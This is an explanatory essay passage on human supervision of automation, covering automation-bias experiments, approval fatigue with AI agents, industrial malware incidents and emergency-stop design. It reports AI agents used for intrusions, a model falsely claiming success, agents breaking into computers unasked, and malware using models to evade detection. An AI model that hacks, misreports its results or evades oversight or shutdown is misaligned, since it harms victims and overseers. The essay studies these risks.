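A low average accident rate does not make each new automated function safe. The 2024 figures give a rate of one fatal accident per 5.8 million flights. The 737 MAX had two fatal accidents in well under a million flights before regulators grounded it, even though it was a new version of a familiar plane and the aviation industry investigates its accidents more thoroughly than almost any other.

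## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Airliners still carry pilots partly so that somebody can take over when the automation fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this arrangement is weaker than it looks. Designers who try to eliminate people from a process still leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. As the automation improves, these tasks become rarer and harder, and people get less practice at them.

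An experienced plant operator changes the output with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so someone who has watched an automated plant for years may control it like a beginner. He may also not know whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from his own clumsy correction. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time to do this.

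A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues suggests that skills can fade quickly. Doctors at four clinics had begun using AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. In examinations without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop.

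Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails, and FirstEnergy's control room operators took far too long to notice this in 2003. Good automation can also hide a fault. If a tank leaks, a controller that keeps it full will open the inlet valve further, and the level will look normal until the valve is fully open and can no longer make up for the leak.

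Bainbridge's deepest objection is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than people do, a person cannot check each decision as the computer makes it. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Wiener had worried about the same difference in speed. Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies and industrial experience, and other psychologists later tested parts of it in the laboratory.

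### Missed failures

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored the gauges and corrected most faults, and they had to catch the faults it missed. For some participants, the program caught the same proportion of faults throughout, while for others its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant program were much worse than the others at catching the faults it missed.

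*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail a version with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The program corrected either 14 or 9 of them, leaving two or seven for the participant, who had ten seconds to respond to each. People whose program's correction rate varied were soon catching more than 80% of the remaining faults, while the detection rate of the others stayed low. When the experimenters switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, the others improved but did not catch up.

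Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that people would form an early opinion of a machine that always behaved in the same way and then stop questioning it, which they called complacency. It made no difference whether the constant program caught 14 faults or 9.

The word may be unfair to the participants, because the experimenters had told them to concentrate on steering and fuel. Both groups had the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the difference between the groups, but they may help explain why people looked at the gauges so little. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, participants caught the failures very efficiently under either kind of program. Over half an hour, at least, a supervisor with nothing else to do may therefore be much better at catching failures than one with two other jobs.

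### Wrong prompts

In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a similar flight task with 100 events that called for pressing a button, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had a program that displayed prompts telling them what to do. It gave no prompt for six of the events and a wrong one for another six. The experimenters told these students that the program could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

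In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka writes that students with the automated aid missed 41% of the events for which it gave no prompt (errors of omission), compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong prompts (errors of commission), and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. The tendency to rely too much on an automated aid is known as automation bias.

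On average, the students underestimated the aid, judging its instructions to be correct 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of some responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

The aid still improved the students' overall score. On the 88 events where it worked properly, students with the aid made about 5 mistakes and those without it made about 16. On the other 12, students with the aid made about 6 mistakes and the others almost none. The aid was therefore worth having unless mistakes on those 12 events were nearly twice as harmful as mistakes on the rest, and in a cockpit they could easily be more harmful than that.

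Skitka's group then tried some obvious remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member did not help, although the second person also had multiplication problems to solve. Displaying "Verify" with every prompt did not help either, nor did telling students they had to check. Explaining the two kinds of error to students in advance reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6, but had no effect on omissions.

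### Do professionals do better?

Students working for course credit have little training and nothing to lose, so they probably make more mistakes than a professional crew would. But the aid in Skitka's experiment failed on 12 of 100 events, while a pilot may go years without a serious failure, which makes it harder to stay alert. The laboratory percentages therefore cannot be used as estimates for an airliner or a power station, and they may be too high or too low.

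Tests with professionals find the same kinds of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots received a false message about an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine, yet they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone did not justify this. Some of them might have checked more carefully in a real flight, where shutting down an engine has real consequences.

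Experience seems to make people less likely to follow wrong suggestions from automated systems, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

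A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, and that automation bias affects the decisions of teams as well as individuals. It also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They cannot eliminate it, but Skitka's explanation of the errors reduced one kind by about a third.

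### Taking back control of a car

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from an automated car, with 4,556 participants in total. The experiments measured the time from a warning or hazard to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 76 metres. Averages for individual groups of drivers ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

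Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds, or another 37 metres. Drivers were a second faster the second time they had to take over. This matters because participants in an experiment may face several take-overs in an hour, while the owner of a reliable automated car may go months without one.

Drivers also responded more slowly when they were given more time. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which people had no reason to hurry. The figures therefore reflect how fast drivers chose to respond as well as how fast they could, and 2.72 seconds is not the minimum that a person needs. It is also not a safe warning period for designers to use, because conditions that made drivers slower on average also made their response times vary more. A warning period that suits the average driver could be far too short for the slowest.

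Touching the brake also doesn't show that the driver has understood the situation. Bainbridge's plant operators needed at least 15 minutes to understand theirs. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and nearly all the others used simulators, where a late reaction can't injure anyone.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar detects. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men on board. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, so the battery's crew thought a missile was heading towards them.

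The defence minister Caplin (2004) summarised for Parliament the causes found by the British inquiry. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and the rules for firing in self-defence did not protect friendly aircraft well enough. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which meant that it was working separately from its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew knew less than usual about the aircraft around them.

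The crew had about one minute to decide. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's published summary, Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that US Central Command's investigation found the crew had followed procedures and had not been negligent.

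On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which attacked the radar. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that Patriots also appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Two of the 11 targets they destroyed were therefore friendly aircraft.

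The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, carried out the official American review. SpaceNews reported that the panel found Patriot systems had too much autonomy and that their crews should have played a greater part in choosing targets. The panel also criticised the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft and the failure to combine Patriot data with data from other sensors. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel wrote that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and wondered why nobody had fixed it.

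A bigger role for the crew would not necessarily have saved the Tornado, because it was people who decided to fire. They were working from a wrong classification with little other information, and their training favoured firing. Telling them to be more sceptical would also have been risky, since a crew that waits to be sure about a real anti-radiation missile may be killed by it. Better identification equipment would have reduced both that risk and the risk of firing on a friendly aircraft.

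### Approving the actions of AI agents

Supervising an AI agent often means answering a long series of permission requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default before it changes files or runs most commands. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic was concerned about approval fatigue, in which people who see many harmless requests stop reading them.

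The 93% approval rate does not prove that users had stopped reading. If 2% of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them. A user who refused 7% of requests at random would approve 93% of the harmful ones. To tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, a company has to know what share of the harmful requests each one stopped.

Experienced users of AI agents are less likely to approve each action individually. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for hundreds of sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This could be a sensible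 use of attention, but it exposes them to the monitoring problems that Parasuraman found.

There is better evidence on how well people catch errors in AI advice. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. All had taken a course on using AI that covered checking its output. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, and the others scored 85%. The trial was small and used written cases, so it does not show how often doctors would miss such errors with real patients.

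*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies of people working with AI in fields such as healthcare and law, and noted that research on modern AI workplaces was still limited. Research on agents is especially limited. An agent's request may depend on dozens of earlier steps, so a user who sees only the latest command may not be able to judge it, however carefully they read it.

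Anthropic's alternative uses a second AI model to check the actions and block dangerous ones. In the company's own tests, this checker missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Fatigue does not affect it, but nobody has published a comparison with attentive human reviewers on the same cases.

### When supervision works

In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning that five American missiles were on their way. He correctly reported it as a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Petrov had a few minutes to decide, a reason to doubt the new system, and the freedom to report his own judgement instead of the computer's. The Patriot crew had less time and less information, and their training encouraged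 them to agree with the computer.

A person in the loop keeps control only under conditions like Petrov's. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. She thought a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. When failures are slower, people can take over if they practise. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

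Supervisors also need the authority to disagree with the system. If a hospital tells its doctors that they can overrule an AI system but requires a written justification only when they do, the doctors will probably overrule it less often than they should.

Employers can test whether supervisors are paying attention. At many airports, software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Companies could similarly mix harmless imitations of dangerous requests into the requests an AI agent sends for approval, and count how many of the fakes reviewers refuse. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. The airport method avoids this loss of trust if screeners learn immediately which pictures were tests.

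## Viruses and other malware in control systems

Malware in the computers that control machinery can give an outsider control of it and hide this from the operators. Many people who run a waterworks or a power station get every reading through those same computers, so they have no second source to check, whereas Petrov could check his computer's warning against ground radar.

### How malware takes control of a process

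Most industrial machinery runs on programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that read sensors, work through a stored program many times a second, and control pumps, valves and motors. To take over the machinery, malware has to reach the controller, usually through other computers that communicate with it. The malware then changes the controller's program or sends it commands. If it also falsifies or blocks the readings on the operators' screens, they have no reason to intervene.

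Suppose a pump raises the water in a tank by 10 centimetres a minute, and the tank overflows at 5 metres. If malware freezes the displayed level at 3 metres and keeps the pump running, the tank overflows after 20 minutes, while the screen still shows 3 metres. An alarm that relies on the same reading stays silent. A separate float switch wired directly to the pump's motor would still stop the pump, because its signal does not pass through a computer.

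Attackers have done much the same to real machinery in the United States, according to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning issued with six other agencies in April and updated in July. The attackers connected to controllers that their owners had left open to the internet, copied and altered the programs, and manipulated the data on operators' displays. At one site the new program ran the machinery as before but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so a system could become dangerous without any warning to its operators.

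### Why industrial controllers are exposed

A company may replace its office computers every five years but keep a controller for 20 or more, because the machine it runs still works. Fixing the controller's software can mean stopping production, so owners put it off. Many controllers also communicate through protocols that predate the internet. One of the most common, Modbus, dates from 1979, and its original version cannot check who sent a command, which was reasonable when anyone sending one had to be inside the factory.

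Companies later linked their factories to office networks so that managers could follow production, and to the internet so that contractors could make repairs remotely. A controller that obeys any correctly written command may now receive one sent from another continent. Small utilities are especially vulnerable. The security company Tenable, quoted in Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026), says they typically have little money and no security staff for their control systems. Some use remote-access programs made for consumers.

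### Slammer at Davis-Besse

Malware can stop operators from seeing what their equipment is doing even if nobody aimed it at them. On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm spread around the world through a fault in Microsoft's database software, sending copies of itself to random addresses. David Moore and colleagues later estimated that it reached 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. It infected computers at FirstEnergy, the Ohio company whose alarms failed before the blackout seven months later, and spread from the company's office network to the network of its Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

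FirstEnergy had a firewall that blocked the kind of traffic Slammer used. In a notice to American reactor operators, the nuclear regulator NRC (2003) explained that the worm came in through a consultant's data line, which joined the company's network behind the firewall. The worm produced so much traffic that the plant's computers could not communicate. The display of the main safety readings failed at 4:50 pm and was down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The plant's process computer failed at 5:13 pm and was unavailable for more than six hours.

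CBS News reported that operators used the two systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, although neither formally counted as safety equipment. Operators still had an analogue backup to the safety display, according to a story on the mailing list Information Security News, and the worm did not affect the plant's control and protection functions. Slammer existed only in the infected server's memory, so the staff removed it by shutting the server down. They then installed Microsoft's patch and reconnected the machine.

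Microsoft had released that correction six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it. The NRC had also warned companies in February 2002 about connections that bypassed their defences. FirstEnergy's IT staff dealt with the warning without telling the plant's engineers, much as they failed to tell the control room about the broken alarm servers in August 2003.

The reactor had been out of service since early 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap of its vessel. The incident therefore put nobody in danger, but it also does not show how well the crew would have coped with only the older instruments if the reactor had been running.

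### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm designed to damage one particular plant. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010 and identified its target as the plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges enriched uranium by spinning it as a gas. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had made the worm, though neither government has officially confirmed this. The plant had no internet connection, so the worm travelled on USB sticks.

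Researchers at Symantec and the German engineer Ralph Langner worked out what Stuxnet did by disassembling its code. One version raised the frequency of the centrifuges' motors from 1,064 hertz to 1,410 for 15 minutes, let them run normally for about 27 days, and then slowed them almost to a standstill for 50 minutes. The stress on a spinning rotor rises with the square of its speed, so the higher speed increased the stress by (1,410 ÷ 1,064)² − 1, or about 76%.

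An older version of Stuxnet closed valves so that pressure built up inside the centrifuges. According to Langner, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop throughout the attack. The recording went to both the operators' screens and the controller's program, so nothing in the readings would alert the operators or trigger the automatic protection.

Iran removed about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security thought Stuxnet was a plausible cause, though centrifuges of this type also often broke without sabotage. The operators could have stopped the machines at any time, but they probably blamed the damage on poor workmanship or bad luck and so had no reason to.

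By September 2010 Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran. It did almost nothing unless it found the right arrangement of equipment. Its makers could not call it back once it was loose, but they had set it to stop spreading in June 2012.

### Triton

In 2017 attackers got into the separate protective system of a petrochemical complex at Rabigh, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, and installed malware, later called Triton, that could rewrite that system's program. The security company FireEye published the first analysis that December.

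Each protective controller had several processors that compared their results. In August 2017 the results stopped matching, apparently because of a mistake by the attackers, and the controllers shut down part of the plant, as designed. Investigators looking for the cause found Triton, which had gone undetected after an earlier shutdown in June.

The attack did not damage the plant, and the operators could keep it shut until they had removed the malware. If the attackers had disabled the protection and then interfered with the main controllers, they could have caused an explosion or released poisonous hydrogen sulphide. Nobody knows whether they intended to do either, since they never got that far. In 2022 American prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian government research institute with the attack.

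Triton weakens the assumption that a second controller is an independent safeguard. The protective system had a separate task, but attackers could reach it over the plant's network. It also had a physical key switch to prevent changes to its program, but staff had left the switch in the position that allowed them. The FBI's 2026 warning advises owners of another maker's controllers to set the physical switch, which malware cannot turn, to "run".

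### Ukraine's power grid

Attackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015, 2016 and 2022. Western governments and security companies attribute the attacks to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence.

| Date | Target | Effect | How power returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2015 | Three regional distribution companies | About 225,000 customers lost power | Crews closed switches by hand within about six hours |
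| 17 December 2016 | A transmission substation near Kyiv | Part of the city lost power | Staff switched manually after a little over an hour |
| 10 October 2022 | A substation at an undisclosed site | An outage of undisclosed size, during missile strikes | No details published |

In 2015 an operator at an electricity company watched the cursor move across his screen and open one circuit breaker after another. He tried to regain control, but the intruders had locked him out. They also erased computers, disabled the equipment that relayed commands to the substations, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the outage. However, the substations still had switches that people could operate on site. Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway, who analysed the attack for the American electricity industry, noted that the companies attacked had to run parts of their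 networks by hand for a long time afterwards.

The 2016 attack used malware called Industroyer, which could send the commands to open the breakers without a person entering them. In 2019 Joe Slowik, an analyst at the security company Dragos, argued that the attackers had also tried to disable the relays that protect power lines from overload. If this had worked, engineers restoring power by hand might have wrecked their own equipment. The attempt failed, so Slowik had to infer this part of the plan from the code.

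According to the security company Mandiant, the attackers in October 2022 used the control software that was already at the substation, so they did not need specialised malware to attack it.

Ukraine's grid operators avoided longer blackouts by switching manually, which they could do because they still had the old equipment and enough people who knew how to use it. A company that has automated its substations more thoroughly may have neither. Bainbridge's point that operators lose skills they rarely use therefore applies to recovery from attacks as well as from ordinary breakdowns.

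### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and severe cold, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that supplied heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, reported in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that the attackers destroyed the software of the devices connecting each farm to the grid operator. The operator could no longer monitor or command the farms remotely, but they kept generating electricity. The team added that even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

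At the large heating plant, the attackers released a wiper, a program that destroys data. Security software detected it using decoy files that legitimate programs would not change, and stopped it on more than 100 machines where it had already begun to run. The attackers tried a modified version the same day, which also failed. Someone had been exploring the plant's network since at least March, although investigators could not confirm that it was the same group throughout.

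A smaller plant, which heated the homes of about 50,000 people, did lose control of its machinery. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attackers became active in the network at about 5:30. Around 7:00 they stopped several controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. The staff started repairs at about 7:30 by resetting the controllers and loading backup copies of their programs. They did not know that the attackers were still in the network and would stay there until 10:10. The plant was soon running again, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

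The plant's staff assumed that a contractor doing maintenance had caused the shutdown by mistake, and they reported it only for information. The computer emergency team suspected an attack because it knew about the others that day. The investigation took more than three months because the resets had erased the controllers' records and the attackers had ruined the device through which they got in, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). Investigators traced the attack back to one of the wind farms and a private mobile network used by the grid operator. The network's settings allowed any device on it to contact any other, which is common in Poland and probably elsewhere.

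Investigators disagreed about who was responsible. The Polish team linked the first set of attacks to a group that Western analysts associate with Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security companies ESET and Dragos had named a different group with moderate confidence. The Record reported a formal attribution to the FSB in July 2026, but the Polish team has not attributed the attack on the smaller plant to anyone. Forensic evidence can often establish what happened to a machine within minutes, even when the attackers' identity remains in doubt for months.

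### Water and refrigeration in 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers interfered with control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. That figure counts every system where investigators found evidence of malicious activity, and not all of these communities necessarily lost service, according to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*. The FBI had reports from at least seven states of attacks that had degraded water operations. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that the attacks hit nine systems in Michigan and that most utilities kept operating by switching to manual control.

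In the small city of Braham, workers noticed that the well supplying the water tower had stopped working before any automatic alert reached them. The mayor told CBS News that they isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes (*U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*). The tower holds about two days' supply, so nobody went without water. In Perrow's terms, the system was loosely coupled. An electricity grid has almost no such reserve, so a shutdown of the same length would have left customers without power until it ended.

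Officials did not publicly name the attackers at the time. Tenable suspected CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but investigators were also considering whether the attackers were trying to pass as Iranian. CyberAv3ngers had compromised at least 75 devices from a single manufacturer in a campaign that began in November 2023. By August 2026 it had developed ways of attacking several manufacturers' controllers, according to Palo Alto Networks research reported in The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026). The article also links the group to attacks in October on refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets, where the attackers made units heat and defrost continuously to spoil the food.

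American agencies warned in November that such attackers could also prevent staff from seeing the current temperature, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*, though staff could still check it with an ordinary thermometer. In their advice, officials increasingly assume that some attacks will succeed. In July the American, British, Australian and Canadian authorities published guidance on isolating vital control systems from other networks, and the Americans urged operators to plan and practise running essential services by hand.

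### Malware that escaped its makers

In most of these attacks, somebody chose the target and the timing. Slammer was different because its unknown author could not direct it after releasing it. Other malware has escaped its makers' control in the same way, and these cases are the closest in history to software that nobody controls.

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the early internet on 2 November 1988. He apparently meant it to spread quietly. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy before installing itself. Morris worried that administrators would fake a positive answer to keep it out, so he had it install itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine. If the worm reached an infected computer another 70 times, it would install about ten extra copies, and many machines became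 too slow to use.

When Morris realised what was happening, he had no more power to stop the worm than anybody else, even though he had written it. He and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late to help. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and other universities analysed the worm and distributed fixes over the next two days. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines, about a tenth of the internet, is a rough guess from the time.

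NotPetya did far more damage, which the White House put at more than $10 billion worldwide. On 27 June 2017 it spread through an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. The American and British governments attribute it to Russian military intelligence. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. It spread from firms' Ukrainian offices to their networks in other countries, and also reached Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft. At Chernobyl, staff had to measure radiation by hand. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, and moved much of its cargo without computers in the meantime.

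NotPetya's makers included no way to stop it remotely. It is uncertain whether they meant to harm only Ukraine and lost control of it, or did not care where it spread and gave up control deliberately.

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Every day it checked a changing list of web addresses for instructions. A group of companies and researchers began registering the addresses so that the people controlling the worm could not use them. Those people responded with a version that generated 50,000 possible addresses a day instead of 250. They used the infected computers briefly in April 2009 to install other malware, including fake security software, and then seem to have abandoned them.

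The Conficker worm kept spreading with nobody giving it orders. In 2016 the owners of the Gundremmingen nuclear plant in Germany found it on a computer that displayed data about moving fuel rods. The computer had no internet connection, and the malware did not affect the reactor. The journalist Mark Bowden reported in 2019 that Conficker was still on about half a million computers. Nobody could order all these copies to stop, so they disappeared only as owners cleaned or replaced their machines.

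### Is there always a person behind it?

A sceptic could reply that people write malware for their own purposes, so an operator who loses control loses it to another person. This was true of the Ukrainian operator who watched his cursor in 2015. A person was moving it, and cutting that person's connection would have ended the attack. Police, diplomats and security staff know how to deal with human opponents, and such cases provide little evidence about machines with objectives of their own.

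The sceptic's reply fits Stuxnet less well. Stuxnet's makers chose the objective and the means, but they had no live connection to the controllers at Natanz, so they could not have stopped an attack halfway through. Control had passed from the operators to a program carrying out the instructions of people who were absent. With the Morris worm and the abandoned copies of Conficker, someone was responsible for the release but no longer controlled what followed. The reply establishes that people are responsible for such programs, but not that they can stop them.

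These worms were still far from a takeover. They copied themselves, which could be called an objective in the sense that a thermostat has one, but they did not use the machines they reached to gain anything further. Conficker's authors programmed it to block security websites and updates, which made it harder to remove. When defenders found a way round this, only its authors could respond, and after they left, its methods never changed again. Cohen proved that no detector can catch every virus, but defenders have a much easier task against a single fixed program they have already analysed.

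The worms also show that a program can avoid interruption, the fifth premise of the takeover argument, with little ability. Conficker, which has no intelligence, avoided removal from some machines for over a decade because it had many copies and most of the machines' owners were not looking for it. Keeping control of a machine is much harder when its owner is actively trying to recover it, and the owners of the controllers in Poland and Minnesota regained control within hours.

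### Malware directed by AI

Attackers now use AI to write malware and, in some cases, to carry out much of an attack. In August 2026 five American agencies warned of an active threat to a widely used family of industrial controllers made by Siemens. The NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes attackers using AI to write scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies thought this greatly reduced the expertise and time needed to attack a control system. They described the activity as reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption.

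The wiper used against the manufacturer in the Polish attack contained a function that investigators thought a language model had probably written, because its style differed from the rest of the code and its comments made no sense. The function worked, but it was inefficient. It overwrote only part of each file, apparently to save time, but did so in a way that was slower than overwriting the whole file.

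AI developers have reported more ambitious uses. In August 2025 Anthropic said that a criminal had used its programming agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November it described an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that its model had done 80% to 90% of the work and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts and informed the victims. Some outside researchers complained that it had published too little technical evidence for anyone to check its claims.

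In these cases people still chose the targets and could stop the agent, but they had delegated most of the steps. Somebody who approves six decisions in a long operation supervises it about as loosely as the busiest users of programming agents supervise theirs. An attacker can lose track of what an agent is doing, just as a legitimate operator can, and has less reason to be careful about the consequences for others. AI agents have also broken into computers without anyone asking them to, which is a different problem.

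Unlike Conficker, a program that consults an AI model while it runs could change its methods without an update from its authors. Google reported in November 2025 that it had found early examples. One, which Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine, used a language model to write its commands instead of storing them in its code. Another was meant to have a model rewrite its code regularly to avoid detection, but it was still experimental and could not yet break into a victim's network.

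Such malware depends on an outside model, so the company that runs the model can cut off new instructions by closing the account. Malware could avoid this by carrying its own model, but even a fairly small one with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. Many industrial controllers have a few megabytes of memory or less, so the model would have to run on a larger computer nearby, where defenders are more likely to notice it. Experiments on whether AI models can copy themselves to new machines give some evidence of how long this obstacle will last.

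If an attacker lost contact with malware that carried a capable AI model, nobody would be directing it, as with Conficker after 2009, but defenders could not count on its methods staying the same. If they closed one way in, it might find another, and it might keep looking for as long as it had a computer to run on. Neither the American warning nor the reports by Anthropic and Google describe such a program at large. Much of the protection against one would be the same as for older malware. A controller that nobody can reach from the internet is hard to attack with any program, and a crew that has practised working by hand can keep the water running while others clean the computers.

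## Why complex machines are hard to shut down

The crews in Braham and at the Polish heating plant could stop their controllers, load clean programs and start again, because a pump can stand still for an hour without hurting anyone. Many machines are harder to stop, even without an intruder. Engineers therefore have to decide during the design stage how a machine will stop.

### How engineers design a stop

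The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three kinds of stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once. Moving parts coast to rest, or a mechanical brake catches them.
- Category 1 uses the motors to brake, and cuts the power when the machine is standing still.
- Category 2 also brakes under power but leaves the power on, as when a robot arm waits for its next part.

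An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power could move again. If the power is cut at once, a heavy saw blade may spin for a minute, when its motor could have stopped it in a few seconds. But braking under power relies on the electronics that drive the motor, which may have failed, so designers often add a timer that cuts the power after a few seconds whether or not the braking has worked. Under a companion standard, ISO 13850, an emergency stop overrides every other command and stays in force until a person releases it by hand. Releasing it must not restart the machine.

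A watchdog timer can stop or restart a frozen computer without needing a person to notice the problem and press a button. The timer counts down towards zero, and a working program keeps resetting it, perhaps every tenth of a second. If the program freezes, the resets stop and the timer runs out, which triggers the shutdown or restart. A watchdog on FirstEnergy's alarm program in 2003 could have warned the control room within seconds that the program had stalled. Programmers have to place the reset instruction carefully, because the timer never runs out if that instruction is inside the loop where the program gets stuck.

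A dead-man switch monitors the operator instead of the program. A train driver, for example, has to keep a pedal pressed, and the brakes come on if he releases it. In January 2003 a driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs held the pedal in place. The train left the rails on a bend at about 117 km/h, killing him and six passengers. Many trains now also have a vigilance device, which applies the brakes if the driver does not respond to a regular signal.

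An emergency stop must not depend on the part it is meant to stop. In a lift, a spring presses the brake on and electricity holds it off, so a power cut stops the lift. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the rods drop in if the current fails. The Therac-25 lacked this separation, because the same software positioned the turntable and checked its position. The cut-out switches on the Boeing 737 MAX disconnected the stabiliser's motor without going through the flight computer. A separate computer is not always enough, since Triton's makers reached the protective system in Saudi Arabia over the plant's network. The robot in the off-switch game has no emergency stop by this standard, because the switch works only if the robot decides not to disable it.

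### No immediate safe state

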